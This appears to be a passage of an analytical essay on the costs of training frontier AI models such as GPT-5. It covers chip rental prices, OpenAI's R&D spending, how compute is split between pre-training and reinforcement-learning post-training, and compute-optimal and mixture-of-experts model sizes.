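The AI Futures Project's forecast of $2 billion was well above this trend. Growth of 2.4 times a year from GPT-4's $40 million gives about $330 million by August 2025, or $650 million if the compute is rented, which is about a third of the forecast. The group based its forecast on OpenAI's projected spending, and OpenAI's total spending was growing faster than the cost of record training runs.

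Costs have since risen more slowly than Cottier and colleagues projected, at least for models with public estimates. *The price of the frontier*, by Poleg, charts Epoch AI's data up to July 2026 and shows that the record training cost had grown roughly tenfold since GPT-4. At the projected 2.4-fold annual growth, it would have grown about 18-fold. The true record may be higher, because Epoch AI has little data on the training compute of closed models released after early 2025. Industry leaders had expected much faster growth. Meyer reports that in 2023 Dario Amodei predicted billion-dollar models for 2024 and said there might be a $10 billion model by 2025.

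The depreciation rate has also fitted the H100 badly. SemiAnalysis found some customers renewing H100 contracts in early 2026 at the same hourly price they had agreed two or three years earlier. Owners could still earn as much from renting out their chips as before, so a training run cost them more in lost rent than the formula estimates.

### Grok 4

The best public comparison for a 1e27 FLOP run is Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. Epoch AI estimates that xAI trained it with about 5e26 FLOP, half the amount forecast for GPT-5, using 246 million H100-hours. Epoch AI calculated the cost in two ways, one using rental prices of $1.90 to $2.20 an hour and the other using hardware depreciation plus electricity, and both gave a median of $490 million. Both calculations use the same number of hours, so their agreement supports the prices but not the hours, which Epoch AI based largely on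 vague public statements by xAI.

Doubling Grok 4's cost gives $980 million for 1e27 FLOP, well below the $1.4 billion for 694 million H100-hours at $2 each. The difference comes from utilisation. To perform 5e26 FLOP in 246 million hours, H100s would have to average about 57% of their 16-bit peak, above the usual 30% to 50%. Perhaps xAI did part of the training in 8-bit, or the estimate of either the compute or the hours is off. At 40% utilisation, Grok 4 would have taken about 350 million hours and cost around $700 million.

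Electricity would be a small part of the cost, based on Epoch AI's figures. Training Grok 4 took about 310 gigawatt-hours, or 1.26 kilowatt-hours per chip-hour, including cooling and other equipment. At that rate, a run of 1e27 FLOP on H100s at 40% utilisation would use about 870 gigawatt-hours. At 8 to 20 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity would cost between $70 million and $175 million, less than a tenth of the forecast $2 billion.

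GPT-4.5 probably cost nearly as much as Grok 4. Epoch AI's ranges for its cluster size, training time and hourly price give a cost of $130 million to $1.2 billion, but 70,000 chips running for 127 days at $2 per chip-hour come to about $430 million. *GPT 5*, a web page that collects reporting on the model, cites a December 2024 *Wall Street Journal* estimate of around half a billion dollars in computing costs for a six-month run.

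### The same run at 2026 prices

Chip rental became much more expensive in 2026. SemiAnalysis, which surveys more than a hundred buyers and sellers each month, found that the price of an H100 on a one-year contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. Demand for AI coding agents and for image and video generation had used up the spare capacity. By mid-October, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026), customers were paying $2.74, while the median advertised price was $3.53.

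Advertised prices are a poor guide to what an AI company pays. Providers set them for customers who want a few chips at short notice, and rarely change them. IntuitionLabs, a vendor that compares cloud prices, found H100s advertised for between $1.49 and $12.29 an hour. Most rental happens under private contracts of six months or more.

At 40% utilisation, a 1e27 FLOP run needs 278 million chip-hours on Blackwell chips. Their rental price varied even more than the H100's. The investor Tunguz (2026) cites an index from the marketplace Ornn in which the hourly price of the B200, the standard Blackwell chip, rose from $2.31 in early March to $4.95 in late April. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) reports a price of $9.52 in late November. The next table applies these prices to the run.

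| Chip and type of price | Price per chip-hour | Cost of 1e27 FLOP | Price from |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100, one-year contract, October 2025 | $1.70 | $1.2 billion | SemiAnalysis |
| H100, one-year contract, March 2026 | $2.35 | $1.6 billion | SemiAnalysis |
| H100, transactions, October 2026 | $2.74 | $1.9 billion | EconoTimes |
| B200, index, early March 2026 | $2.31 | $0.6 billion | Tunguz |
| B200, index, late April 2026 | $4.95 | $1.4 billion | Tunguz |
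| B200, implied price, November 2026 | $9.52 | $2.6 billion | EconoTimes |
| GB200, list price, 2026 | $10.50 to $27 | $2.9 to $7.5 billion | IntuitionLabs |

The costs in the B200 rows are slightly too low because the 278 million hours are for GB200 systems, whose chips have a peak speed about 10% higher. Using Nvidia's measured speed for 16-bit training on the GB200 would add another 17% to the cost.

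A Blackwell chip does the work of about 2.5 H100s, so it makes the run cheaper only if it costs less than 2.5 times as much per hour. In March 2026 the two chips cost about the same, so using Blackwell would have cut the run's cost by more than half. At autumn prices, the B200 cost about 3.5 times as much as the H100, so training on H100s would have been cheaper. SemiAnalysis had already observed in the spring that H100s could offer the best value for training, while the newest systems were best at running large models for users.

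The November price may overstate the increase. The data firm Silicon Data measured a rise of only 28% in the B200's short-term price between May and November, the Chinese news site TMTPost reported in *11月英伟达B200现货租赁价格较半年前上涨28%*. Applying that rise to Ornn's late-April price gives about $6.30 an hour, or roughly $1.8 billion for the run. Contract prices rose less, by 22% for one-year contracts and 14% for two-year contracts.

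A large AI company probably pays less than any of these autumn prices, since much of its capacity comes from contracts it signed earlier. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, and Epoch AI expects OpenAI's computing power to grow about fourfold again. If both figures hold and all the money goes to chips in use, OpenAI pays an average of about $1.55 an hour per H100-equivalent. That is just under $4 an hour for a Blackwell chip, or about $1.1 billion for a run of 1e27 FLOP. The forecast of $2 billion was reasonable for H100s in early 2025. By late 2026, a company with OpenAI's contracts could do the same run for perhaps half as much, while a newcomer would have to pay $2 billion or more.

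### What the price of the run leaves out

Final training runs account for only a small part of what OpenAI spends on developing models. Epoch AI analyzed the company's 2024 spending using figures that OpenAI had shown to investors, as reported by *The Information* and the *New York Times*. According to those figures, OpenAI spent $3 billion on training compute, $1.8 billion on running models for users, and $1 billion on research compute. The $1 billion was one year's share of a cost that OpenAI spread over several years. Epoch AI assumed two years, which brings research compute to $2 billion, and training and research compute together to $5 billion.

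Epoch AI then estimated the cost of the final run for each model that OpenAI released or announced between spring 2024 and spring 2025. GPT-4.5 was by far the largest. Epoch AI puts GPT-4o at 1e25 to 5e25 FLOP, which would cost between $14 million and $70 million at $2 an hour and 40% utilisation. The reasoning training for models such as o1 took between 1% and 30% of the compute of their base models. With mid-range estimates, all these runs cost roughly $500 million in total, a tenth of the $5 billion. With every estimate at its high end, they cost around $2 billion, still less than half.

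The total is uncertain, partly because the investor documents date from September 2024, so their figures for the last quarter were projections. If OpenAI spread its research compute over three years rather than two, the total would be $6 billion. It is also unclear how OpenAI distinguishes training from research, so Epoch AI combines the two. Epoch AI checked the figures against OpenAI's revenue of about $3.7 billion and its reported heavy losses, and found them consistent with computing costs of around $6 billion.

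The other roughly $4.5 billion paid for experiments, data generation, test runs and failures. According to the *Wall Street Journal* report quoted in *GPT 5*, OpenAI made at least two large training runs for Orion, the project that became GPT-4.5, and each ran into new problems. The first began in mid-2023 as a test of a new design and went so slowly that a larger run seemed likely to take far too long. Epoch AI's figure for GPT-4.5 covers only the run that produced the released model. Some of the $4.5 billion also went into models OpenAI had not yet released, including GPT-5. A fast-growing company always spends part of its budget on the next, larger model, so the ten-to-one ratio overstates the development cost of any single model.

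### Five billion dollars in four months

For GPT-5 itself, Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho (2026), in *Can AI companies become profitable?*, estimated a development cost by choosing a period. They counted all of OpenAI's R&D between the release of o3 on 16 April 2025 and the release of GPT-5 on 7 August. First they estimated R&D spending for the whole year at about $15 billion:

| Item | 2025 spending |
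|---|---|
| Computing on AI chips | $8.3 billion |
| Staff, including shares | $4.6 billion |
| Data, including human experts and training tasks | $1 billion |
| Other computing costs, such as networks | $0.6 billion |
| Offices and administration | $0.4 billion |

Spending was growing about 2.3-fold a year, so the period before GPT-5's release accounted for around 35% of the total, or $5 billion. The staff share for the year was about 31%, near the bottom of the range that Cottier and colleagues found for earlier models.

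If compute spending followed the same pattern, OpenAI spent about $2.9 billion on R&D compute in those four months. The $2 billion run the AI Futures Project expected would have used more than two thirds of that. OpenAI had put only about a tenth of its 2024 R&D compute into final runs, so it would have had to start prioritizing final runs over other R&D.

Sevilla and colleagues call their calculation illustrative, because research can't be cleanly assigned to one model. GPT-5 drew on earlier work on o1 and o3, which falls outside the four months, and some of the work within those months was for later models. The yearly total may also be too low. Five months later, Zitron (2026) was the first to report OpenAI's audited accounts for 2025, in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*. According to the Chinese financial news agency Cailianshe, in *上市前夕“负重”狂奔！OpenAI去年支出高达340亿美元*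 (2026), about $19 billion of the $34 billion in spending went on R&D. Applying the same 35% to that figure gives $6.7 billion for the four months.

Sevilla and colleagues compared the estimated $5 billion in R&D spending with what OpenAI earned while GPT-5 and its update GPT-5.1 were its main models, from August to December 2025. Revenue from all products was about $6 billion, and the computing to run the models cost $4 billion. That left a gross profit of $2 billion before salaries and marketing, which is less than half the R&D spending and about equal to the forecast price of the final run alone. The result depends on how long a model stays competitive, and they note that Google's Gemini 3 Pro had arguably overtaken GPT-5's base model within three months. They don't conclude that GPT-5 was a bad investment, since the research also benefits later models and a strong model attracts customers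 and investors.

### Two billion dollars in 2026

OpenAI plans to spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, about three times what it spent in 2025. A $2 billion run would take 4% of that budget, or two weeks of spending, compared with six weeks at the 2025 rate. The budget also covers computing for users. About half of the 2025 computing bill went to R&D, and if that share is unchanged, $2 billion equals about a month of R&D compute.

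Anthropic has a smaller budget but is expanding quickly. Epoch AI cites reports that Anthropic would double its computing spending from about $3 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to $6 billion in the second, or $2 billion a month. Anthropic has also agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for part of xAI's Colossus 2 data centre and all of Colossus 1, which has the equivalent of about 300,000 H100s. At 40% utilisation, Colossus 1 alone could complete 1e27 FLOP in 96 days. The rent for those days would be at most $4 billion, and less after subtracting the share for Colossus 2. Epoch AI thinks Anthropic may be paying well above the normal price.

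Both companies can fit a $2 billion run into their budgets, but OpenAI depends on outside money to do so. It expects to burn $45 billion in cash in 2026, on revenue of $35 billion, and another $40 billion in 2027, according to Dina (2026), in *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’*. Its operating loss in the latest quarter was about $13.5 billion, compared with $567 million for Anthropic. In February, OpenAI gave investors a long-term computing target of around $600 billion, and by July the figure was $856 billion, according to Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*.

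## How should the budget be split between pre-training and post-training?

A budget of $2 billion does not determine how large GPT-5's base model would be, because OpenAI could spend the money on either stage of training. AI Futures Project gave a range of 20% to 90% for post-training's share. It suspected that AI companies were also unsure of the best ratio and kept any evidence they had as a trade secret. Researchers have since published some evidence, mostly from small models.

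### What each split would buy

By the square-root rule, the size of a new base model compared with GPT-4.5 is:

relative size = √(pre-training compute of the new base ÷ pre-training compute of GPT-4.5)

The split determines the first quantity, but the second is uncertain, so the table uses three values. These are 1.2e26 and 6e26 FLOP, the low and high ends of the range for GPT-4.5, and Dean's estimate of 3e26 FLOP.

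| Post-training share | Pre-training compute | Relative size if GPT-4.5 took 1.2e26 | If it took 3e26 | If it took 6e26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 8e26 FLOP | 2.6 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| 50% | 5e26 FLOP | 2.0 | 1.3 | 0.9 |
| 90% | 1e26 FLOP | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

The group wrote that giving post-training a 20% share would leave enough pre-training compute for a model "2-3x the size of GPT-4.5". A model of that size needs four to nine times GPT-4.5's compute, so this holds only if GPT-4.5 took between 0.9e26 and 2e26 FLOP. If it took 3e26 FLOP, which is Dean's figure, the new base model would be 1.6 times as large, and many users might not have noticed the difference.

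The wording has another problem, which does not depend on GPT-4.5's compute. The group's model sizes for the two options differ by a factor of two to three, but a budget of 8e26 FLOP is only 1.6 times 5e26. Under the square-root rule, it supports a model 1.26 times as large. Even if OpenAI had run out of new text and put all the extra compute into size, the model would be only 1.6 times as large. The group gave no calculation for these sizes, and they are best read as rough impressions.

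Raising post-training's share of compute from 20% to 50% would shrink OpenAI's base model by only about a fifth, while giving post-training two and a half times as much compute. Going from 50% to 90% is much less worthwhile, because it shrinks the base model by more than half and adds only 80% to post-training compute.

### The shares developers have used

The forecast took its lower bound of 20% from R1, but DeepSeek later published its own figures, which were much lower.

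DeepSeek used 147,000 chip-hours, according to the cost breakdown in *DeepSeek R1*, an online summary of how the company trained the model: 101,000 for R1-Zero (an experimental model that learned to reason by RL alone), 5,000 to create fine-tuning data, and 41,000 for R1 itself. The chips were H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China. At $2 an hour, the total cost was $294,000. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, put R1-Zero's RL at 3.75% of its pre-training compute, which implies about 2.7 million hours of pre-training. The three items would then be about 5% of total chip-hours, or under 2% without R1-Zero.

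Counting in FLOP gives a similar answer. Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1* accepts 3e24 FLOP for DeepSeek-V3, the base model, and calculates that the chips ran at about 23% of their 8-bit peak. At that speed, 147,000 chip-hours would amount to about 1.8e23 FLOP. A 20% share would have taken four times as much, so the forecast's lower bound was well above anything DeepSeek had done.

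The bound was still a sensible guess about where the companies were heading. Epoch AI cites an estimate that post-training compute could grow tenfold every four months. At that rate, it would rise from 1% of pre-training compute, the usual level before reasoning models, to parity in eight months. Khatri and colleagues note that OpenAI increased RL compute more than tenfold between o1 and o3, and that xAI did much the same between Grok-3 and Grok 4. Most companies were still some way from parity in mid-2025, when SemiAnalysis' *Scaling Reinforcement Learning* described their spending on RL as generally small next to pre-training.

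xAI is the exception. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *How Well Does RL Scale?*, describes a chart from the launch video for Grok 4, in July 2025, in which RL compute appears to match pre-training compute. That would be a share of 50%, the same as in the forecast's middle option. But the chart is hard to square with outside estimates. If Grok 4 started from a base like Grok-3, at 4.6e26 FLOP, and received as much compute again in RL, it would have taken about 9e26, nearly twice Epoch AI's estimate. Perhaps xAI's chart measured chip time, or perhaps one of the estimates is wrong. Ord thought in October 2025 that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had not quite reached parity but were probably close.

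Some developers now publish much more about both stages. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* describes a 2026 reasoning model with 35 billion active parameters and 33.55 trillion training tokens, which comes to 7e24 FLOP of pre-training. Microsoft pre-trained it on 8,192 GB200 chips at about 20% utilisation. Failures and slowdowns took up 51 hours, or 10% of the total, which implies that the main phase lasted about 510 hours and used 4.2 million chip-hours. The largest RL job ran on 4,864 newer GB300 chips. A job of that size would take 36 days to use as many chip-hours as the main pre-training phase, so post-training's share can't be worked out without knowing how long the RL jobs ran.

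Microsoft's method also shows why the post-training share of a model can be hard to define. Microsoft trained three specialist models by RL: one for science, mathematics and competitive programming, one for coding agents, and one for helpfulness and safety. It then fine-tuned a single model on answers from all three and finished with a short round of RL. Counting only that last round would leave out most of the post-training work. When a better base model became available, Microsoft fine-tuned it on successful answers from the earlier RL runs and continued from there. The final model therefore benefits from RL compute that Microsoft had used on older base models.

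### How much pre-training does reasoning training replace?

Epoch AI estimates that the techniques behind reasoning models let a developer reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training compute. In its hypothetical example, OpenAI spent $200 million on pre-training GPT-4.5 and $2 million on post-training it. With the new techniques, the same $2 million of post-training could bring a $20 million base model to the same level. Total training cost would fall from $202 million to $22 million, and the post-training share would rise from 1% to 9%.

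Epoch AI calls this a rough estimate from limited data and notes that the saving varies with the benchmark. The saving also applies only to the final run, not to the many experiments developers need to make the new techniques work.

The estimate explains why a company would want some reasoning training, but it is little help in deciding how to divide 1e27 FLOP, because it compares old and new methods at the same post-training budget of $2 million. A company choosing between $400 million and $1.8 billion needs to know how much more improvement the extra money would bring. Epoch AI claims that researchers could now triple post-training compute and gain at least as much as from tripling pre-training compute. That makes the choice easy when post-training is 1% of the budget, since tripling it raises the total by only 2%, but when post-training is 50% of the budget, tripling it doubles the total.

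### Measuring the returns to RL

For RL, researchers have no measure of returns as standard as prediction error is for pre-training. Khatri and colleagues, most of whom worked at Meta, proposed one based on the pass rate, the share of attempts in which a model solves a problem. They fitted this curve:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) ÷ (1 + (C_mid ÷ C)^B)

R is the pass rate after RL compute C, and R₀ is the starting pass rate. A is the ceiling that the pass rate approaches as compute increases. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B determines how steep the curve is. If B is 2, the model has made 10% of the gain at a third of C_mid and 90% at three times C_mid. Beyond that, more compute adds very little unless the developer raises the ceiling.

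Khatri and colleagues used over 400,000 GB200 chip-hours to test the curve, mostly training a model with 8 billion parameters on about 53,000 mathematics problems. Every 100 training steps, the model attempted each of 1,000 held-out problems 16 times. The researchers varied the RL algorithm one element at a time, then combined the best choices into a recipe they called ScaleRL. In their largest run, of 100,000 chip-hours, they fitted the curve to the first 50,000 hours, and the rest followed the prediction closely. A mixture-of-experts model with 17 billion active parameters also stayed close to its curve from 16,000 to 45,000 chip-hours.

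The ceiling depended on the method. ScaleRL's ceiling was 0.61, higher than those of the published recipes in the comparison. In one test, calculating the model's last layer at higher numerical precision alone raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Repeated runs differed by only about 0.02, so this was a real improvement. Many other popular techniques changed how quickly the model reached its ceiling but hardly moved the ceiling. Letting the model write longer answers, up to 32,000 tokens, slowed progress at first but led to a better final result. The most effective change was using a bigger model. The mixture-of-experts model surpassed the 8-billion-parameter model's results with a sixth as much RL compute.

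A company with such a curve could tell when its RL run was close to the ceiling and stop it. To choose a split in advance, it would also have to know how the ceiling changes with pre-training compute, which Khatri and colleagues left to future work. The forecast's middle option is also much larger in scale, with 5e26 FLOP of post-training. That is more than a thousand times the 3.6e23 FLOP that 100,000 GB200 hours would provide at 40% utilisation, and RL usually runs at much lower utilisation.

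A single pass rate can also be misleading. Khatri and colleagues measured it on problems of the same kind as those in training, because this makes the curve smoother. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained two models of 12 and 14 billion parameters on the same 48,000 mathematics problems and tested them in other subjects as well. Both improved at mathematics, but on many of the other tests one model got better while the other got worse. The researchers also compared a saturating curve with a straight line on a logarithmic scale. How well each predicted later results depended on the training problems and the subject of the test.

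Cheng and colleagues also found that after RL, a model usually solved more problems at the first attempt, but given 1,024 attempts at each problem, it often solved fewer than the base model because it relied on a smaller set of strategies. One exception was BoxNet, a puzzle the base model rarely solved, where RL raised the 14-billion-parameter model's success rate from 3.8% to 9.9% for a single attempt and from 34% to 51% for 1,024 attempts. Whether RL seems worth its cost therefore depends partly on how many attempts the user can afford.

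### Ord's case that RL scales poorly

When OpenAI announced o1, it published two charts showing that the model's accuracy on AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose with RL compute and with the compute used to think about each question. Ord compared the slopes and found that a hundredfold increase in thinking compute raised accuracy from about 20% to 80%, while a hundredfold increase in RL compute raised it from about 33% to 66%. The RL line is about half as steep on a logarithmic scale, so matching the gain from a hundredfold increase in thinking compute would take about a 10,000-fold increase in RL compute.

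A later OpenAI chart covering the training of both o1 and o3 fits this estimate, with accuracy rising from about 26% to 88% as RL compute grew 10,000-fold. Ord also found that o3 needed about three times as many tokens as GPT-5 to get the same results on two other benchmarks. By his rule, a threefold increase in thinking has the same effect as a tenfold increase in RL, so this result is consistent with GPT-5 having ten times o3's RL compute.

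Ord then compared RL with the hundredfold increases in pre-training compute between GPT generations. He cites estimates by Jones and Epoch AI that it takes about 1,000 times more thinking to match a hundredfold increase in training. RL needs twice as many factors of ten as thinking does for the same gain, so matching one GPT generation would take a millionfold increase in RL compute. Ord attributes the difference to the small amount of information in each grade. During pre-training, the model receives a correction for every token, while in RL it may write thousands of tokens and then learn only whether the final answer was right.

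Until then, scaling up RL had added little to the cost of training because companies had started with so little of it. In Ord's illustration, raising RL from 1% to 10% of pre-training compute increases the total cost of training by less than a tenth. Once RL and pre-training use equal compute, another tenfold increase in RL multiplies the total by 5.5. Ord concluded that companies would soon be unable to scale RL cheaply, and that further gains would have to come mostly from letting models think for longer, which costs money every time someone uses them.

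Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), a reply to Ord, agrees that more thinking is often the cheaper option for a task the model can already solve. But it considers the 10,000-fold figure weakly supported, because OpenAI had removed the numbers from the compute axis of its charts and Ord had to read the slopes off a handful of points. OpenAI also had little reason to make RL efficient while it was such a small part of the budget, and better algorithms and better training problems have probably improved the returns since then. Epoch AI gives the example of ScaleRL, whose curve was more than twice as steep as that of GRPO, the algorithm behind R1, though in much smaller runs than OpenAI's.

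In the curve that Khatri and colleagues fitted, B was about 2 for ScaleRL in one set of runs, which means a model needs only four times the compute to go from 20% to 80% of its total gain. On OpenAI's charts, accuracy needed 10,000 times the compute to rise from 20% to 80%. These are different experiments, and ScaleRL reached a ceiling of only 0.61 on its own problems. Still, the slope from OpenAI's early models clearly doesn't hold for RL in general.

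Epoch AI also objects that thinking gets cheaper over time. To reach about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens in April 2025. GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million in December, at roughly a third of the cost. Epoch AI estimates, very roughly, that the cost of a given level of ability falls five- to tenfold per year. It warns that benchmarks may exaggerate this trend, because small distilled models tend to do better on them than in real use.

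### From returns to a split

A simple model connects these estimates to the forecast's percentages. Suppose a tenfold increase in pre-training spending always adds *a* points to a model's ability, and a tenfold increase in post-training spending always adds *b* points. An extra dollar then achieves more in a stage that has received less money. At the best split, the last dollar adds the same amount in both stages, which happens when spending is proportional to the points:

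best post-training share = b ÷ (a + b)

By Ord's figures, two tenfold increases in pre-training are worth six in RL, so *b* is a third of *a* and post-training should get 25%. Epoch AI wrote in 2025 that tripling post-training is at least as useful as tripling pre-training. If that is right, the share should be at least 50%. The two estimates cover the lower half of the forecast's range. A share of 90% would be right only if a tenfold increase in post-training were worth nine times as much as one in pre-training, and neither estimate supports such a large advantage. Epoch AI was describing a period when post-training was still small, and the returns may have fallen since.

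The stages probably affect each other, though the model treats them as independent. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, tested this with chess, which let them repeat the whole process many times. They pre-trained models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters on records of human games, fine-tuned them on written-out lines of play, and then used RL on chess puzzles. They ran 36 combinations of pre-training and RL.

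Pre-training helped in two ways. Models with a lower prediction error ended up better after the same amount of RL, and models that had seen more games improved faster during RL. With a small budget, it was best to spend nearly everything on pre-training, but the best RL share grew with the budget. For a model with 20 million parameters, it rose from 5% to 32%. Shen and colleagues then fitted a formula to all their runs and used it to find the best split at each budget. The best RL share rose from about 20% at the budget where a 50-million-parameter model was the best choice to 28% at the budget where a 680-million-parameter model was.

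These shares are for solving a puzzle at the first attempt. When the models had 16 attempts, RL barely helped the larger ones, and more pre-training was often the better use of compute. Shen and colleagues also trained a 1-billion-parameter language model on mathematics and again found that longer pre-training led to better results and faster progress in RL, but they did not search for the best split in that experiment. Their formula covered budgets of up to 1e21 FLOP, a millionth of what the forecast assumed for GPT-5, and chess puzzles are a much narrower task than those OpenAI trains for.

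In *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026), a theoretical study that covers pre-training, fine-tuning and RL together, the best RL share first rises with the total budget and then falls. This casts doubt on a continued rise, which could put the RL share far above 28% at 1e27 FLOP. Pre-training always gets the largest share in the model. The best RL share is larger when the fine-tuning examples contain more errors in their intermediate steps, because those errors make fine-tuning less effective. Companies that can buy or generate very good worked solutions may therefore need less RL.

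### A share of FLOP, of time or of money

The forecast assumes that any share of the $2 billion budget buys the same share of the 1e27 FLOP. This works for pre-training, but each operation in RL costs several times as much because the chips spend most of their time generating rollouts, which uses them inefficiently.

During pre-training, a model processes thousands of tokens of existing text at once, but during a rollout it has to finish each token before it can begin the next. For every token, the chip must fetch the model's parameters and the stored results for the text so far, which takes longer than the arithmetic. Developers can generate many rollouts at once so that they share each fetch of the parameters. But the stored results take up more memory as the rollouts get longer, which limits how many fit on a chip. Microsoft AI allows up to 128,000 tokens per rollout and found that memory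 for these results was the main bottleneck on single-answer problems.

Counting operations understates the share of hardware that RL uses to generate rollouts. *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (2026) gives the usual count for a model with N parameters. Generating a rollout of D tokens takes 2 × N × D operations, since it involves only a forward pass. Training on the rollout takes another 6 × N × D, as in pre-training, so generation is a quarter of the total. In Microsoft's largest RL job, however, 4,096 of the 4,864 chips (about 84%) generated rollouts, and only 768 updated the model.

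If those 768 chips worked as efficiently as chips do in pre-training, the whole job ran at about a fifth of pre-training's efficiency. The true figure may be a little better, because Microsoft generates many rollouts that it never trains on, which adds operations to the count. It starts with 16 attempts at each problem. If fewer than 5% or more than 80% succeed, it drops the problem, since RL works by comparing good attempts with bad ones. Otherwise it continues to the full 128. It also discards rollouts from model versions that are too old. If it threw away half of all rollouts, the efficiency would be about a quarter of pre-training's.

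Number formats add to the difference. Microsoft did much of its pre-training in 8-bit, but used 16-bit throughout RL because small discrepancies between the chips that generate and the chips that update could make training collapse. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (2026) divides RL compute into generating, updating and grading, and notes that grading takes almost no compute when a program checks the answer but a substantial amount when another model does. Two runs with the same total FLOP can therefore differ a good deal in how they use it and what they cost.

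The next table shows what $2 billion would buy if it could pay for 1e27 FLOP of pre-training and each post-training operation cost four times as much as a pre-training one.

| Post-training share of money | Pre-training | Post-training | Total | Post-training share of FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 8e26 FLOP | 0.5e26 FLOP | 8.5e26 FLOP | 6% |
| 50% | 5e26 FLOP | 1.25e26 FLOP | 6.3e26 FLOP | 20% |
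| 90% | 1e26 FLOP | 2.25e26 FLOP | 3.3e26 FLOP | 69% |

None of the three options reaches 1e27 FLOP. At a 90% share, OpenAI would spend the full $2 billion on a run about the size Dean estimated for GPT-4.5. To reach 1e27 FLOP with operations split evenly between pre-training and post-training, OpenAI would have to pay $5 billion.

Training time grows in the same way. With half of the operations in RL at a quarter of the efficiency, the 289-day run on 100,000 H100s would take about 720 days. Shen and colleagues counted FLOP rather than time in their chess experiments because time depends heavily on hardware and software, which makes it a poor basis for comparing training methods. A company paying for the chips has to consider time as well. DeepSeek's 5% is a share of chip-hours, and if its rollouts were as inefficient as Microsoft's, post-training made up only a little over 1% of R1's FLOP.

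## When is a larger base model worth training?

The first option in the AI Futures Project's forecast was a new base model, larger than GPT-4.5, that would take about 80% of the compute budget, or 8e26 FLOP. Training it would take 231 days on 100,000 H100s at 40% utilisation. The same compute could produce very different models, some of them too large to serve to users at a reasonable speed on 2024 chips.

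### The compute-optimal size

Researchers describe a model's prediction error, usually called its loss, as a sum. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, start from the standard formula, which comes from Hoffmann and colleagues:

L = E + A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β

E is the error that even a perfect model would make, because the next word is rarely certain. The second term is the error from having too few parameters, and the third is from training on too few tokens. A, B, α and β are constants that researchers fit to small training runs. With a fixed amount of compute, a developer can add parameters only by cutting tokens, which lowers the second term and raises the third. The compute-optimal model has the lowest total error.

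Researchers often express this balance as a ratio of tokens to parameters, r. Substituting r × N for D in C = 6 × N × D gives the size of the model:

N = √(C ÷ 6r)

At the textbook ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, 8e26 FLOP is enough to train a model with 2.6 trillion parameters on 52 trillion tokens. Meta's experiments for Llama 3 pointed to a ratio of about 40 at 4e25 FLOP. Applied to 8e26 FLOP, that ratio would mean 1.8 trillion parameters and 73 trillion tokens. *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (Chai and Xiong, 2026) found a ratio of about 25 with much smaller models. The best ratio depends on the data and the training method, but this uncertainty matters little here because doubling the ratio at fixed compute shrinks the model by only 29%.

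These figures are for dense models, which use every parameter for every token. If GPT-4 had 280 billion active parameters, as outsiders estimate, a dense model trained on 8e26 FLOP would need six to nine times as much computation per token as GPT-4 every time someone used it. A mixture-of-experts model avoids much of that computation by using only some of its parameters for each token.

### Sparser models

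In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer contains many small networks, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. Sparsity is the share of the model's parameters that a given token doesn't use. A model with eight total parameters for every active one has a sparsity of about 88%. At 30 to 1, sparsity is about 97%.

Abnar, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Parameters vs FLOPs*, trained models with up to 98% of their experts idle, using budgets from 3e19 to 1e21 FLOP. At every budget, the sparser models had lower loss. The best sparse models had more total parameters than the best dense ones but fewer active parameters, so each token took less computation and the same budget covered more tokens.

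Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI hardware and scaling, estimates from the charts of these experiments that a model with a ratio of 8 to 1 matches a dense model trained with three times as much compute, but needs three times as many tokens per active parameter. At 30 to 1, he estimates that both multiples are six. If a dense model needs 40 tokens per parameter, the sparse models need 120 and 240. The table applies these ratios to 8e26 FLOP.

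| Type of model | Tokens per active parameter | Active parameters | Total parameters | Training tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 20 | 2.6 trillion | 2.6 trillion | 52 trillion |
| Dense | 40 | 1.8 trillion | 1.8 trillion | 73 trillion |
| Mixture of experts, 8 to 1 | 120 | 1.1 trillion | 8.4 trillion | 126 trillion |
| Mixture of experts, 30 to 1 | 240 | 0.7 trillion | 22 trillion | 179 trillion |

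If the threefold saving holds at 8e26 FLOP, the 8-to-1 model would be as good as a dense model trained on 2.4e27 FLOP, more than twice the whole budget. But 8e26 FLOP is almost a million times the largest budget in the experiments, so the exact multiple is unreliable.

Sparse models also have weaknesses that the loss doesn't capture. Abnar and colleagues compared models with the same loss and found that the sparser ones did worse at reading comprehension, perhaps because they do less computation per token. Sparse models may be able to make up for this by writing out a chain of reasoning. In a test on school mathematics problems, one mixture-of-experts model gained more from longer answers than expected for dense models with the same number of active parameters.

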